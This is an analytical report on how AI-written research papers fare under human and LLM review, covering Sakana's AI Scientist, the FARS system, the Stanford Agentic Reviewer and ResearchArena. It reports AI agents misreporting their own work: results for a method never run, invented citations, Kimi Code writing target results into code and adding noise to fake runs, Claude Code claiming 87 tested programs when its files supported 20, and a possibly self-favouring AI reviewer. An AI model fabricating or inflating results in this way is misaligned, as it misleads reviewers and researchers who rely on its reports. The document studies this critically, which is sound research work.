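The organisers never made a final decision on whether to accept the paper, because the team had agreed in advance to withdraw all three papers whatever the reviews said. The team did so because the field had not settled whether to publish machine papers. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted the paper, and Sakana AI acknowledged that the organisers could still have rejected it.

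The individual ratings are also unreliable. One of the reviewers who gave the first paper a 6 reported a confidence of 2 out of 5, which on this form means the reviewer quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper. One reviewer gave the pest paper a 7 and thought its experiments supported its findings, while another gave it a 3 and called its conclusions misleading.

### Errors the reviewers could not see

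The first paper tests whether an extra penalty during training helps a small network solve unseen arithmetic problems. The penalty didn't help, and the paper reports this plainly, which suited the workshop. The paper also states that the 200 test problems did not appear in the training data. But Yamada and colleagues inspected the code and found that the program drew both sets at random from the same small pool without removing duplicates. They put the overlap at about 57% of the test set.

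The real overlap between the training and test sets was probably almost total. The team's check used the digits 1 to 9 and two operators, which allow only 162 different problems, so a thousand random training examples would include practically all of them. Two hundred random test problems would contain about 115 distinct ones, or 57% of the test set, so the published figure looks like the number of distinct problems divided by the size of the whole test set. Whether the overlap was 57% or almost total, the experiment hardly tested what the paper set out to test.

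The paper has other faults that a careful reader could have caught. Its text describes two network designs as equally accurate, but its figure shows one at 100% and the other well below that. It also credits a famous network design to a textbook rather than to its inventors. Neither of the two published reviews mentions these faults. The reviewers ask for a clearer rationale and for experiments on more kinds of network and more tasks, which are sensible requests if the reported results are sound.

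More seriously, the paper on wrong labels reports that a standard method for correcting overconfident predictions brought only limited improvement, but the system had written the code for that method and never run it. One reviewer noticed that the method's effect was unclear, but it took an artifact audit, which checks a paper's claims against its code, logs and raw outputs, to find out why. Workshop reviewers don't normally do such audits, so they rate the write-up on the assumption that it is true.

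### The arithmetic of one in three

Imagine a system whose papers are exactly as good as the typical submission to this workshop, so that each has a 70% chance of acceptance. If it submits three, the chance of at least one acceptance is

1 − 0.3³ = 0.97

and the chance of at most one is

0.3³ + 3 × 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.22

An average system that submitted three papers would almost always get at least one accepted, so the single acceptance is not evidence that the AI Scientist is better than average. An average system would get at most one accepted about a fifth of the time, so the two rejections are only weak evidence that the AI Scientist is worse than average. A much weaker system, with only a 20% chance of acceptance for each paper, would still get at least one of three accepted about half the time.

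With one success in three papers, the exact 95% confidence interval for the system's acceptance rate runs from about 1% to 91%. If the true rate were below that range, a result this high would occur less than 2.5% of the time, and if it were above the range, the same would be true of a result this low. The result is therefore consistent with a system that almost never writes an acceptable paper and with one that nearly always does.

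This range is very wide, and it covers only papers that people had selected. The acceptance rate for the other 34 write-ups is unknown, though it would presumably have been lower.

### The argument over the test

Lu and colleagues call blind peer review "perhaps the ultimate and fairest test" of such a system, and compare it to the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Machine papers face the same reviewers, form and standard as everyone else's, and reviewers can't mark a paper down because a machine wrote it. Lu and colleagues submitted only three papers because the organisers did not want to overburden the reviewers. They argue that without the manual selection the system would still have produced the same three papers, along with many others, at a greater total cost.

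Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, disagreed about the selection. He told TechCrunch, in *Sakana claims its AI-generated paper passed peer review*, that the result showed what humans and AI can do together, because people had chosen outputs they thought might be accepted. Both sides have a point. One example is enough to show that the system can write a paper that blind reviewers rate above the bar, however many others were discarded, but the selection matters a great deal when estimating how good its papers usually are.

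Human researchers also drop their failures before submitting, so some selection is fair. But people did the selecting here, and that included checking that the code worked, which is a large part of a researcher's job. *The AI Scientist-v2*, the abstract the team presented at the workshop, acknowledges that verifying the system's outputs takes a lot of time.

Others objected to the venue. Mike Cook of King's College London told TechCrunch that junior researchers often do the reviewing at new workshops like this one, and pointed out that its subject was negative results. Sakana AI replied that science badly needs places to publish such results. That is a good defence of the workshop, but the theme may still have made the test easier, because a system that often fails to make its ideas work has an advantage at a venue that welcomes negative results.

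In Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, Jodi Schneider of the University of Wisconsin–Madison said that a mediocre graduate student could also get one paper in three into a venue that accepts 70%. Jeff Clune, one of the leaders of the AI Scientist team, told the magazine that the papers "are okay but not great". According to the magazine, the system clearly beat people on time and cost. Clune estimated that each paper cost about $140, while Schneider thought a student might need a whole semester to write a first accepted workshop paper.

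### Later claims of acceptance

Other companies have reported acceptances, with more human help. The Autoscience Institute says that its system, Carl, had papers accepted at ICLR 2025 workshops before the AI Scientist did. According to Yamada and colleagues, people wrote the related work sections of those papers, which went to a track that took very short papers and had a lower bar for acceptance. They also say the track accepted the papers even though the reviewers' average recommendation was to reject.

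Intology claimed that a paper by its system, Zochi, was accepted at a more demanding venue than a workshop, the main proceedings of the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading conference on language technology. Scientific American reports that people verified the results before submission and handled the correspondence with reviewers. It doesn't report how many papers Intology submitted, so we can't calculate an acceptance rate from its account. One acceptance would be much less impressive from fifty submissions than from one.

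Repeating the AI Scientist's test at a main conference would be harder. Yanan Sui, who oversaw the workshops at ICLR 2026, told Scientific American that the main conference does not allow purely AI-written papers, but that conferences usually can't detect them reliably. Anyone who wants human scores for a large set of machine papers will probably have to recruit the reviewers themselves.

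## FARS: one set of machine papers scored by an LLM and by people

Analemma, the developer of an automated research system called FARS, recruited its own reviewers. In March and April 2026, 55 people reviewed 140 of the system's papers. A public LLM judge, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer (SAR), scored nearly all of the system's output, and its average score was almost two points higher than the human reviewers' average. Nearly half of that gap comes from how the review forms are numbered. The way SAR produces its scores may help explain the rest.

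### How SAR arrives at a score

Yixing Jiang and Andrew Ng built SAR for researchers who want quick comments on a draft. They had in mind a student whose paper was rejected by conferences six times in three years and who waited about six months for each round of reviews.

Jiang and Ng's *Tech Overview* describes how the program reviews a paper. The program converts the uploaded PDF to text and writes search queries about the paper's benchmarks, problem and techniques. It runs the queries on arXiv, a free archive of research papers, and picks the most relevant results by title and abstract. For each of those, it either keeps the abstract or has a language model summarise the full text, with instructions on what to look for. It then writes a review based on the paper and the summaries, without access to the paper's code or data.

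The score comes from a separate step. SAR marks the paper on seven dimensions: originality, the importance of the question, support for the claims, soundness of the experiments, clarity, value to other researchers, and how well the paper relates itself to earlier work. Jiang and Ng did not ask the language model for an overall score. They calculate one with a formula:

score = *b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *b*<sub>7</sub>*x*<sub>7</sub>

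Each *x* is one of the seven marks and each *b* is a fixed number. They found the *b*s by linear regression, which minimizes the sum of the squared differences between the formula's scores and the human scores. They drew 300 ICLR 2025 submissions at random and dropped three withdrawn ones that had no human scores. They fitted the formula on 150 of the rest and tested it on the other 147.

### How well it agrees with people

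On the test papers, SAR's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.42 with one human reviewer's ratings, while the ratings of two human reviewers had a correlation of 0.41 with each other. Spearman correlation compares only the order in which two judges rank the papers. Jiang and Ng conclude that SAR is approaching human-level performance.

With 147 papers, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.5, so the 0.01 difference is not meaningful. The benchmark is also a single reviewer, while ICLR uses several per paper. If two reviewers correlate at 0.41, the average of four would correlate with a fifth at about 0.55. SAR therefore ranks papers about as well as one reviewer and less well than a normal panel.

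Jiang and Ng also tested how well the scores predict acceptance. The AUC was 0.75 for SAR and 0.84 for a single human rating. They warn that this is not an "apples-to-apples comparison", because the area chair had read the human rating before deciding. The rating therefore helped cause the outcome it predicts. A rating the area chair never saw would presumably have an AUC below 0.84, perhaps no better than SAR's.

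SAR may have had an advantage of its own. Jiang and Ng describe no date limit on its search, so for a 2025 submission the program could have found later papers that build on it, or its finished version. Neither would exist for a newly written machine paper.

### Why the scores bunch together

A score fitted in this way varies less than the human scores it imitates. Write *y* for a paper's human score, *ŷ* for the fitted score and *e* for the error, *y* − *ŷ*. On the papers used for the fit, least squares leaves errors that average zero and have no correlation with the fitted scores. If they did have one, a different set of *b*s would have fitted better. The two variances therefore add up to the variance of the human scores:

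Var(*y*) = Var(*ŷ*) + Var(*e*)

*R*² is the share of the human variance that the fit accounts for, Var(*ŷ*) / Var(*y*). Rearranging gives

Var(*ŷ*) = *R*² × Var(*y*)

and, taking square roots,

SD(*ŷ*) = *R* × SD(*y*)

Here *R* is the correlation between fitted and human scores. Unless the fit is perfect, *R* is below 1 and the fitted scores vary less than the human scores.

For SAR, 0.42 can stand in for *R*, so *R*² is about 0.18. Single ICLR 2025 ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.6, so SAR's scores for similar papers should have a standard deviation of about 0.7. The average human rating of a paper had a standard deviation of 1.25 across that year's submissions. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured a standard deviation of 0.62 for SAR's scores of 102 FARS papers. They also found that the gap between accepted and rejected papers,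 among 200 human papers from ICLR 2025, was 1.52 points in the human scores but 0.25 in SAR's.

The formula is sound, because a guess near the average has the smallest expected error when the evidence about a paper is weak. If the seven marks carried no information, the regression would set *b*<sub>1</sub> to *b*<sub>7</sub> to zero and give every paper the average score of the 150 training papers, which was probably close to the 5.12 average for all ICLR 2025 submissions. A paper that doesn't stand out therefore gets a SAR score of roughly 5.

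Bunching also makes a 6 from SAR rarer than acceptance at ICLR. ICLR accepted nearly a third of its 2025 submissions, but only about a tenth of them would get a 6 or more from SAR, whose scores have a mean of 5.12 and a standard deviation of 0.7.

### The same order, different averages

A high rank correlation does not make averages comparable. Suppose people score five papers at 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8, and an LLM judge scores the same papers at 4.4, 4.6, 5.0, 5.2 and 5.6. The Spearman correlation is 1 because the order is identical. But if a machine wrote the first two papers, those papers average 2.5 from people and 4.5 from the judge.

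The regression keeps the overall average right for papers like the 150 in the training set, which were all submissions to a conference for human authors, but not necessarily for other kinds of paper. Among human papers, clear writing and a well-argued claim often go with careful work, and the fitted formula depends on whatever such patterns the training set contained. A fluent machine-written paper with weak experiments could get the same seven marks as a decent human paper but deserve a lower score.

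Jiang and Ng describe their scores as generally well calibrated, citing a chart of how the share of papers with a SAR score of 5.5 or less changes with the average human score. The chart is a useful check on how SAR orders human papers, but it can't show whether SAR scores machine papers too high.

### 166 papers in 417 hours

*FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the Fully Automated Research System (FARS), which produced the papers and works only on AI research. Analemma gave the system nine starting topics, such as continual learning and memory in AI agents, but let it explore others. Of its 166 papers, 94 fell outside the nine topics.

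The system works in four stages. In the first, one agent (a language model that can use tools) reads the literature and drafts a proposal to test a single hypothesis, and other agents criticise it and decide whether to accept it. Proposals must not need human annotation and must fit a fixed computing budget. In the second stage, an agent turns the proposal into an ordered list of experiments. In the third, the system runs the experiments one at a time and, after the main ones, checks whether the results justify further analysis. In the last stage, one agent works out which claims the results support and another writes the paper. The papers are short and can report hypotheses that failed their tests.

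FARS selects very little by the standards of this field. Every accepted proposal moves to the later stages, and if one keeps failing the system's own quality check, FARS uses the best draft it has. Analemma published all 166 papers, including the weak ones, with their code and logs. The papers' catalogue numbers go up to at least 328, so some projects may have been dropped. Even so, the papers are far closer to the system's ordinary output than the AI Scientist's three workshop papers, which people chose from 37 write-ups.

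The run used a cluster of 160 GPUs and cost about $186,000, or $1,120 per paper. That is eight times Clune's estimate for a paper by the AI Scientist.

### The headline of early 2026

FARS first drew attention through its SAR scores. Its first 100 papers averaged 5.05, and the comparison that circulated put this beside the averages for human papers at ICLR 2026, which were 4.21 for all submissions and 5.39 for accepted papers. On those figures, the average FARS paper scored 0.84 points above the average human submission and 0.34 points below the average accepted paper.

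The comparison is flawed because Jiang and Ng fitted SAR to ratings on the 2025 scale, while the human averages use the 2026 scale, which has lower reject scores. The human averages also predate the rebuttal, since ICLR had reset the scores. The next table uses Paper Copilot's averages for both years.

| Comparison set | FARS (5.05) minus the 2026 average | FARS (5.05) minus the 2025 average |
|---|---|---|
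| All submissions | +0.84 | −0.07 |
| Accepted papers | −0.34 | −1.38 |
| Rejected papers | +1.09 | +0.28 |

On the scale that SAR was built to imitate, the FARS papers score slightly below the average submission, and the lead disappears.

The right-hand column is better but still compares a program's scores with people's. Because SAR's scores cluster in a narrow range, even an excellent set of papers would have trouble reaching 6.43, the human average for accepted papers in 2025. The 1.38-point gap therefore probably exaggerates how far FARS is from acceptance. The near tie with all submissions may make FARS look better than it is, since its average of 5.05 is close to the score SAR gives by default.

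The regression would concentrate the scores of a much more uneven set of papers too, so the bunching can easily be misread as consistent quality. In *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, Pal and Mueller (2026) plotted SAR's scores for the first 103 FARS papers and found 75.7% between 5.0 and 6.0, a range they label "Acceptable", with very few at 6 or above. They take this as a sign that FARS consistently produces research of acceptable quality, but a 5 was a rejection on the 2025 form.

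### The human review

Analemma advertised for volunteers on social media and received 583 applications. It selected 88 people, mainly for their academic standing, their reviewing experience and how well their fields matched the papers' topics. Most were PhD students. All had reviewed before, and 72 had reviewed more than 20 papers. Fifty-five of the 88 submitted reviews.

Reviewers used the ICLR 2026 scale and the usual sub-scores, but Analemma changed how they were to judge the papers. It told them not to mark papers down for being short or oddly structured, and to treat a hypothesis that a paper had rigorously disproved as a real contribution, which probably raises scores. It also gave them each paper's code, logs and raw outputs and required them to check the paper's claims against these, which probably lowers scores.

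Reviewers knew that a machine had written every paper, so the rating was not blinded. The set included no human papers for comparison. Reviewers chose which papers to review, with at most three reviewers per paper. If they avoided papers that looked dull or hopeless, the 26 papers that nobody reviewed may be worse than the rest.

Two of the named reviewers co-wrote the FARS paper and work at Analemma. Tang and colleagues don't say how many reviews these two wrote, and they describe the exercise as structured expert analysis rather than an independent conference review.

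Reviewers reported using an LLM for 210 of the 282 valid reviews (74.5%), mostly to polish the language or to summarise. The effect on the scores is unknown, but Sharma and colleagues found that ICLR reviews containing a lot of LLM-written text gave somewhat higher scores.

### What the reviewers gave

| Verdict | Rating on the 2026 scale | Reviews | Share | Same verdict on the 2025 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
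| Strong reject | 0 | 23 | 8.2% | 1 |
| Reject | 2 | 121 | 42.9% | 3 |
| Just below the threshold | 4 | 88 | 31.2% | 5 |
| Just above the threshold | 6 | 50 | 17.7% | 6 |
| Accept or strong accept | 8 or 10 | 0 | 0% | 8 or 10 |

The mean rating was 3.17 and the median was 2. Averaging each paper's reviews first gives a mean of 3.23 across the 140 papers. The random error on these means is about 0.1, or somewhat more because each reviewer wrote several reviews. The sample is therefore large enough to show that these reviewers rated the papers well below the acceptance threshold.

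Sixteen papers (11.4%) averaged 6, the highest score any reviewer gave. Fourteen of them had only one reviewer, and the other two were among the 95 papers with two or three. A paper with several reviewers could average 6 only if all of them gave it a 6.

Those two may not mean much either. Reviewers gave a 6 in about 15% of the reviews of those 95 papers. If they had given 6s at random at that rate, one or two papers would have received only 6s. Of the 45 papers with a single reviewer, 14 (31%) got a 6, which is further from 15% than chance would usually produce. Some reviewers may have picked a paper they already liked, but we can't tell from the published figures.

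Agreement between reviewers was weak. For papers with more than one review, the gap between the highest and lowest rating averaged 2.0 points, or one level on the scale. The ratings were identical for 28% of these papers, one level apart for 47%, two levels apart for 20% and three levels apart for 4%. Tang and colleagues note that disagreement at the big conferences is of the same order. That comparison is fair, but the ratings cover a narrow range, which would keep the gaps small even if reviewers did not agree. Assigning the same mix of ratings at random would produce an average gap of about 2.3 points. The reviews are therefore much better evidence about the whole set of papers than about any one of them.

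Presentation had the highest average sub-score, at 2.46 out of 4, followed by soundness at 2.15 and contribution at 2.00. No reviewer gave a 4 for contribution. Contribution correlated most strongly with the overall rating (0.74), followed by soundness (0.65) and presentation (0.45). Human papers at ICLR show the same order. Tang and colleagues conclude that the system's main problem is what its papers contribute rather than how they read. The averages fit this conclusion, although a reviewer who dislikes a paper may mark it down on everything.

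Tang and colleagues had a language model sort the reviewers' written comments into categories. Complaints about the experiments appeared in 93% of the reviews, including every review that gave a 6. The most common were that the paper used too few datasets or that its result might not hold elsewhere. The short format explains some of these complaints, but reviewers had instructions to allow for it. Reviewers most often praised sound methods, well-designed experiments and a clear motivation, so the typical FARS paper seems to address a sensible question but test it too narrowly.

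### What the code showed

Reviewers recorded a formal integrity problem in 47 reviews (16.7%), covering 39 of the 140 papers (27.9%). In 44% of reviews, they described at least one type of problem on Analemma's checklist, though they did not always call it a violation.

| Problem | Reviews that describe it | Of these, reviews with a formal flag |
|---|---|---|
| Biased or badly designed experiments | 64 | 22 |
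| Contradictions within the paper | 37 | 19 |
| Empty or overconfident reasoning | 31 | 4 |
| Methods or baselines that don't exist or don't match the code | 22 | 20 |
| Fabricated results, or results with no traceable source | 21 | 16 |
| Invented or misused citations | 16 | 13 |
| Mathematical or logical errors | 7 | 3 |
| False claims of novelty | 5 | 1 |

The true rate of serious problems is probably higher than 27.9%. The 47 flags covered 39 papers, so only one reviewer flagged at least 31 of them. Some of these papers had no second reviewer, but for others, another reviewer with the same files presumably missed the problem or judged it less serious. One paper, on choosing which layers of a language model should attend to the whole text, received ratings of 6, 6 and 4, and one of its reviews raised concerns about the artifacts. Analemma later posted it to arXiv after a human integrity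 check, as one of three FARS papers it selected.

Flags appeared in 43.5% of reviews that gave a 0 and in 2% of those that gave a 6. Tang and colleagues take this to mean that integrity problems are concentrated in the weakest papers. It could equally be that reviewers gave a 0 because they found fabricated results, and a 6 because they didn't look closely. Reviewers who gave a 6 were also less confident on average (3.46 out of 5) than those who gave a 0 (4.30).

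Lei Mao's *How Is FARS, The Fully Automated Research System?* shows what a reader can miss without the code. Mao examined a FARS paper that had excited people online and that he called "deceptively well-written". It claimed to speed up a large model made of many specialised parts ("experts") by sending data to them in two passes instead of one. Mao could not see where the saving came from, since the two passes together had to carry as much data as the single one, so he asked Claude to go through the code. According to that analysis, the whole gain came from defects in the program's version of the older method, and the second pass was also too small and could silently drop some of the data.

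### The same papers on both scales

Tang and colleagues also ran SAR on the finished collection. It scored 165 of the 166 papers, and its average was 5.00, compared with the human average of 3.23. They conclude that SAR is more lenient than their reviewers.

The difference of 1.77 points overstates how much higher SAR rated the papers than the reviewers did, because SAR imitates ratings on the 2025 scale and the reviewers used the 2026 one. Converting each human verdict to its 2025 number, as in the last column of the ratings table, raises the average human rating from 3.17 to 3.99 and reduces SAR's lead to about one point. This conversion again assumes that reviewers choose a rating by its wording and not its number.

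The problems that reviewers formally recorded in the audit explain little of the remaining one-point gap. Leaving out all 47 reviews with an integrity flag raises the average human score on the 2026 scale only from 3.17 to 3.40. Reviewers could still have become more sceptical after reading messy code that contained no violation, or because they knew a machine had written the paper. SAR may also give too much credit to fluent writing. Separating these explanations would require mixing in human papers and hiding who wrote each paper.

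SAR's average score is higher than the human reviewers', but it gave a 6 or more to only 1.8% of papers, compared with 11.4% for the human reviewers. One reason is that SAR's scores are bunched together. The other is that some papers had only one human reviewer, and a single rating is much more likely to reach 6 than an average of several. Among papers with two or more reviewers, the human figure is 2.1%, close to SAR's.

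Tang and colleagues don't report whether SAR and the reviewers ranked the papers in a similar order. They have published the papers and almost all of the reviews, so others could work this out. Because the reviewers disagreed so much with each other, even an excellent judge's scores would correlate only modestly with theirs.

The human scores can also be compared with those from ICLR 2026, which used the same numerical scale. The FARS papers averaged 3.23, below the averages for all submissions, rejected papers and even withdrawn papers (3.36). The headline lead of 0.84 points therefore becomes a deficit of about one point when people do the scoring. However, ICLR's reviewers believed that people had written the papers, applied a different standard and did not audit the code. The comparison supports the view that FARS papers were weaker than ordinary submissions, but it does not reliably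 show by how much.

### FARS and its rivals

Only FARS has human reviews of this kind, so Tang and colleagues used SAR to compare it with six earlier systems. They collected the papers that each system's developers had released and scored them all with the same judge.

| System | Papers scored | Mean SAR score | Share at 6 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist (2024 version) | 71 | 2.29 | 0% |
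| The AI Scientist-v2 | 3 | 2.40 | 0% |
| CycleResearcher | 6 | 2.78 | 0% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 7 | 3.19 | 0% |
| ScientistOne | 20 | 4.00 | 0% |
| DeepScientist | 3 | 4.13 | 0% |
| FARS | 165 | 5.00 | 1.8% |

Using one judge for every system removes the mismatch of scales that made the headline comparison unreliable. FARS also leads without any obvious selection of its best papers, whereas the other developers chose which papers to release by their own criteria. Its lead of a full point over ScientistOne's 20 papers is unlikely to be due to chance in the sample.

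The size of the lead is less certain. Tang and colleagues report a lead of about 2.3 points over the other systems' 110 papers combined, but 71 of those papers come from the 2024 AI Scientist, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without them, the others' average rises from 2.74 to 3.55. DeepScientist, the closest rival, has only three papers. The systems also worked on different problems, and DeepScientist concentrated its search on three tasks that people had set. Tang and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses and call the comparison a reference, not a controlled benchmark.

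The lowest averages also lie far outside the range that SAR's formula was fitted to cover. A score of 2.29 is about four of SAR's standard deviations below the average ICLR 2025 submission, and the program can have rated few if any of the 150 training papers that low. The formula scores such papers by extending a straight line beyond the data it was fitted to. SAR does rate them as very poor, but the 2.7-point gap between them and the FARS papers may not be exact.

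Tang and colleagues find it reassuring that people and SAR "agree in direction", arguing that the human average for FARS, 3.23, is still higher than the SAR averages of most earlier systems. But the human panel did not rate those systems, and the human and SAR averages come from different scales. The human average for FARS is also only 0.04 points above AutoResearchClaw's SAR average.

Subtracting a fixed amount from SAR's scores would not give a reliable estimate of human scores. SAR scored the FARS papers about a point higher than human reviewers did, after the change of scale. It gave the three AI Scientist-v2 papers an average of 2.40. These are presumably the papers that the system's developers sent to the ICLR workshop, where human reviewers gave them an average of 4.67. The workshop's lower standard accounts for some of the difference. But when the AI Scientist's own team rated the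 three papers as conference submissions, on yet another form, their average was 2.67, still higher than SAR's. SAR may therefore have scored these papers slightly lower than people would, even though it scored the FARS papers higher, but three papers are too few to be sure.

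## ResearchArena: one LLM reviewer applied to machine, accepted and rejected papers

SAR gave the FARS papers an average score of about 5, which is hard to interpret without its scores for human papers. Zhang and colleagues collected SAR scores for 200 human papers from ICLR 2025, half of them accepted and half rejected, and compared these with the scores of 102 FARS papers and 117 new machine papers.

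### How the agents made their papers

The new papers came from ResearchArena, a simple setup for agents that write and run code. Zhang and colleagues used three commercial agents: Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.6), OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.4) and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code (K2.5). All three models date from early 2026.

Each agent received the name of a computer-science field and short guidelines on how to do research. Five of the 13 fields, including compiler optimisation, needed only a CPU, and the other eight, including computer vision, needed a GPU. The agent chose its own idea, ran the experiments and wrote the paper, with up to three rounds of self-review at each stage. Three attempts per field gave 39 papers per agent, and Zhang and colleagues kept them all.

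Kimi Code took about four hours per paper on average, and Claude Code about 13. The whole run cost roughly $1,000, or $9 per paper, less than a hundredth of the cost of a FARS paper. However, Zhang and colleagues paid for flat-rate subscriptions, so the computing may well have cost more.

### Human papers under the same judge

| Papers | Mean SAR score (SD) | Mean human score | Number of papers |
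|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025, accepted | 5.59 (0.59) | 6.54 | 100 |
| Claude Code | 5.45 (0.70) | – | 39 |
| ICLR 2025, weighted average | 5.42 (0.70) | 5.50 | 200 |
| ICLR 2025, rejected | 5.34 (0.75) | 5.02 | 100 |
| FARS | 5.06 (0.62) | – | 102 |
| Codex | 4.93 (0.85) | – | 39 |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 (0.84) | – | 39 |

These scores reverse the comparison that first drew attention to FARS, in which it was 0.84 points above the average human submission. With SAR scoring both machine and human papers, FARS is 0.28 points below the rejected papers and 0.53 below the accepted ones. The gap to the rejected papers is about three times its standard error, so sampling error is unlikely to explain it.

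The comparison with the average submission is less certain. Zhang and colleagues calculated that average by weighting accepted papers at 32% and rejected papers at 68%. They did not sample withdrawn papers, which had the lowest human scores. Jiang and Ng fitted SAR to a random sample that apparently included withdrawn papers, so SAR's average score over all submissions should be close to 5.1. By that figure, FARS would be roughly level with the average submission and Claude Code would be ahead of it.

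FARS may be at a disadvantage for two other reasons. Its papers are short by design, while SAR was trained on full-length conference papers. The project page also describes the FARS scores as reported by Analemma, so an earlier version of SAR may have produced them.

Claude Code's average score falls between the averages for rejected and accepted human papers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Claude Code matches the average submission on SAR's scores. But the rejected and accepted averages are only 0.25 points apart, and a mean over 39 papers could easily be off by 0.1 or 0.2.

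### How well SAR separates good papers from bad

Human reviewers scored the accepted papers 1.52 points above the rejected ones, about six times SAR's gap. SAR's scores are bunched together, which narrows its gap but would not by itself stop it from ranking papers correctly. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, these means and standard deviations imply an AUC of about 0.60 for SAR and 0.91 for the human averages. The human scores have the usual advantage that area chairs read them before deciding which papers to accept.

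An AUC of 0.60 is well below the 0.75 that Jiang and Ng reported. The difference may again come from withdrawn papers. If Jiang and Ng's sample included many very weak submissions, accepted papers would have been easier for SAR to distinguish from the rest. SAR seems better at identifying poor papers than at separating decent rejected papers from accepted ones.

Zhang and colleagues also read the text of every SAR review and labelled it an acceptance or a rejection. When a review gave no verdict, they judged by its tone. They counted "borderline accept" and "accept with revision" as acceptances.

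| Papers | Share that SAR's review would accept |
|---|---|
| ICLR 2025, accepted | 76% |
| ICLR 2025, rejected | 52% |
| Claude Code | 41% |
| FARS | 22% |
| Codex | 13% |
| Kimi Code | 5% |

A conference that followed these recommendations would accept about 60% of papers instead of 32%, and most of the papers it accepted would be ones that ICLR had rejected.

SAR's review text doesn't always match its score. Some papers that scored above 6 got a negative recommendation, and some that scored around 4.5 got a positive one. This can happen because SAR writes its review and calculates its score in separate steps. Claude Code's papers also rank above the rejected human papers on score but below them on positive recommendations (41% against 52%), though the difference in recommendations could be chance. Zhang and colleagues don't mention hiding which group a review came from when they labelled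 it, and knowing the group could bias a label that depends on tone.

SAR can overlook a paper's limitations. It gave 6.3, one of the highest scores for any machine paper, to a Codex paper whose title calls it a "12-item" pilot. It gave 6.2 to another Codex paper whose title describes it as a case study of a failed attempt to build a benchmark. Both scores are well above the average for accepted human papers. Zhang and colleagues found that SAR tended to treat candour about negative results as a strength, and they think human reviewers would not.

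### Reviewers who could open the files

For a second set of scores, all three agents reviewed each of the 117 papers with read-only access to its code, logs and results. They scored each paper on nine dimensions: novelty, soundness, significance, clarity, reproducibility, experimental rigour, references, reference integrity and result integrity. They also had to search online for similar work and compare every number in the paper's tables with the saved output.

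| Papers by | SAR | Mean of the three reviewers | Claude Code as reviewer | Codex as reviewer | Kimi Code as reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.59 | 4.6 | 2.9 | 6.2 |
| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 5.0 |

The averages fall by 0.86, 0.42 and 0.86 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the fall to what the reviewers could see in the files, but the scale also changed. Their form uses even scores, like ICLR's 2026 form, while SAR imitates the 2025 form, and this difference could account for much of the drop. Their form is also stricter than ICLR's, because a 6 means the paper needs revision and only an 8 means acceptance.

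The choice of reviewers matters even more. Kimi Code had the same files as the others and gave every group of papers a higher average than SAR did. Codex scored the same papers 2.8 points lower on average than Kimi Code. With a different set of three reviewers, the drop could have been twice as large or absent.

Codex was also the only reviewer to rate Codex's papers above Claude Code's. It may have favoured its own work, or it may have given more weight to integrity, since it found more fabricated results than the other reviewers did and its own papers had the fewest.

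SAR's scores for an agent's papers had little relation to the three reviewers' scores. Zhang and colleagues publish both scores for every paper, and the correlation calculated from them is about 0.24 for Claude Code's 39 papers and close to zero for Kimi Code's. SAR gave one Kimi Code paper, on privacy in compressed models, a 5.3, almost the average for a rejected human paper. All three reviewers gave it a 0, which on their form means trivial, wrong or fabricated.

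### What the files contained

Zhang and colleagues then checked all the papers and files by hand. They called an experiment underpowered if, for example, it used one small dataset where several would be normal. They called it a plan mismatch if the agent left out something it had planned or claimed, such as a comparison with an existing method.

| Problem | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
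| Both the results and the described method or settings differ from the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| At least one of the two differs | 72% | 13% | 100% |
| Invented or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Underpowered experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Mismatch between plan and execution | 18% | 21% | 33% |

The paper's headline rates of 31%, 5% and 77% include only papers with both kinds of mismatch. The second row also includes papers with just one kind, which the project page lists separately. By that count, 72 of the 117 papers misreport something about their experiments, including every paper by Kimi Code.

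These mismatches vary in seriousness. A wrong setting in the text may be a slip, and most of the bad references were real papers with the wrong authors or venue. Other cases were clearly fabricated. For a paper on adapting image models to new conditions, Kimi Code wrote the target results into the program and generated the individual runs by adding random variation to them. In a paper on compilers, Claude Code claimed to have tested 87 programs, but its files supported only 20. The three reviewers still gave that paper an average of 5.33, among the highest of all, so access to the files did not guarantee that a reviewer would penalize a mismatch.

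Codex was more honest partly because it attempted less. It planned about six experiments per paper, compared with Claude Code's 11, and often called its papers pilots. The guidelines may have encouraged some of the weak experiments, since they called for a fixed random seed (the number that sets a program's random choices) and the audit counted reliance on a single seed as a flaw. When Codex repeated the eight GPU fields on more powerful hardware, the three reviewers' average score fell from 4.50 to 4.26.

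### Did none of the 117 reach the bar?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the papers meets the standard of a top conference. This is a strong claim, because about 37 of them would have deserved acceptance if they had been as good as ordinary ICLR submissions.

The three reviewers' scores provide part of the support. The best paper, by Claude Code, averaged 6.0, below the 8 that the reviewers' form required. But nobody used that form on human papers, so we don't know how many accepted ICLR papers would average 8 from the same reviewers.

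The rest comes from the researchers' inspection. Two of the four researchers assessed each paper together, using its files and all its earlier reviews. They knew that a machine had written it and had already seen the scores. Their assessment differed from an ordinary conference review because they concentrated on integrity, considering novelty too subjective. They didn't inspect any human papers in the same way. Human researchers also make mistakes in their tables and references, and without a human rate it is impossible to say how much worse the machines were.

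The missing comparison with human papers hardly matters for many of these papers, because a paper with made-up results should be rejected however often people also make up results. But 45 papers, 34 of them by Codex, had no mismatch in results or settings. The case against those 45 is mainly that their experiments were too small or their ideas too close to earlier work. This is plausible, but blinded reviewers could have tested it by reviewing these papers alongside human ones.

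### Newer systems under the same judge

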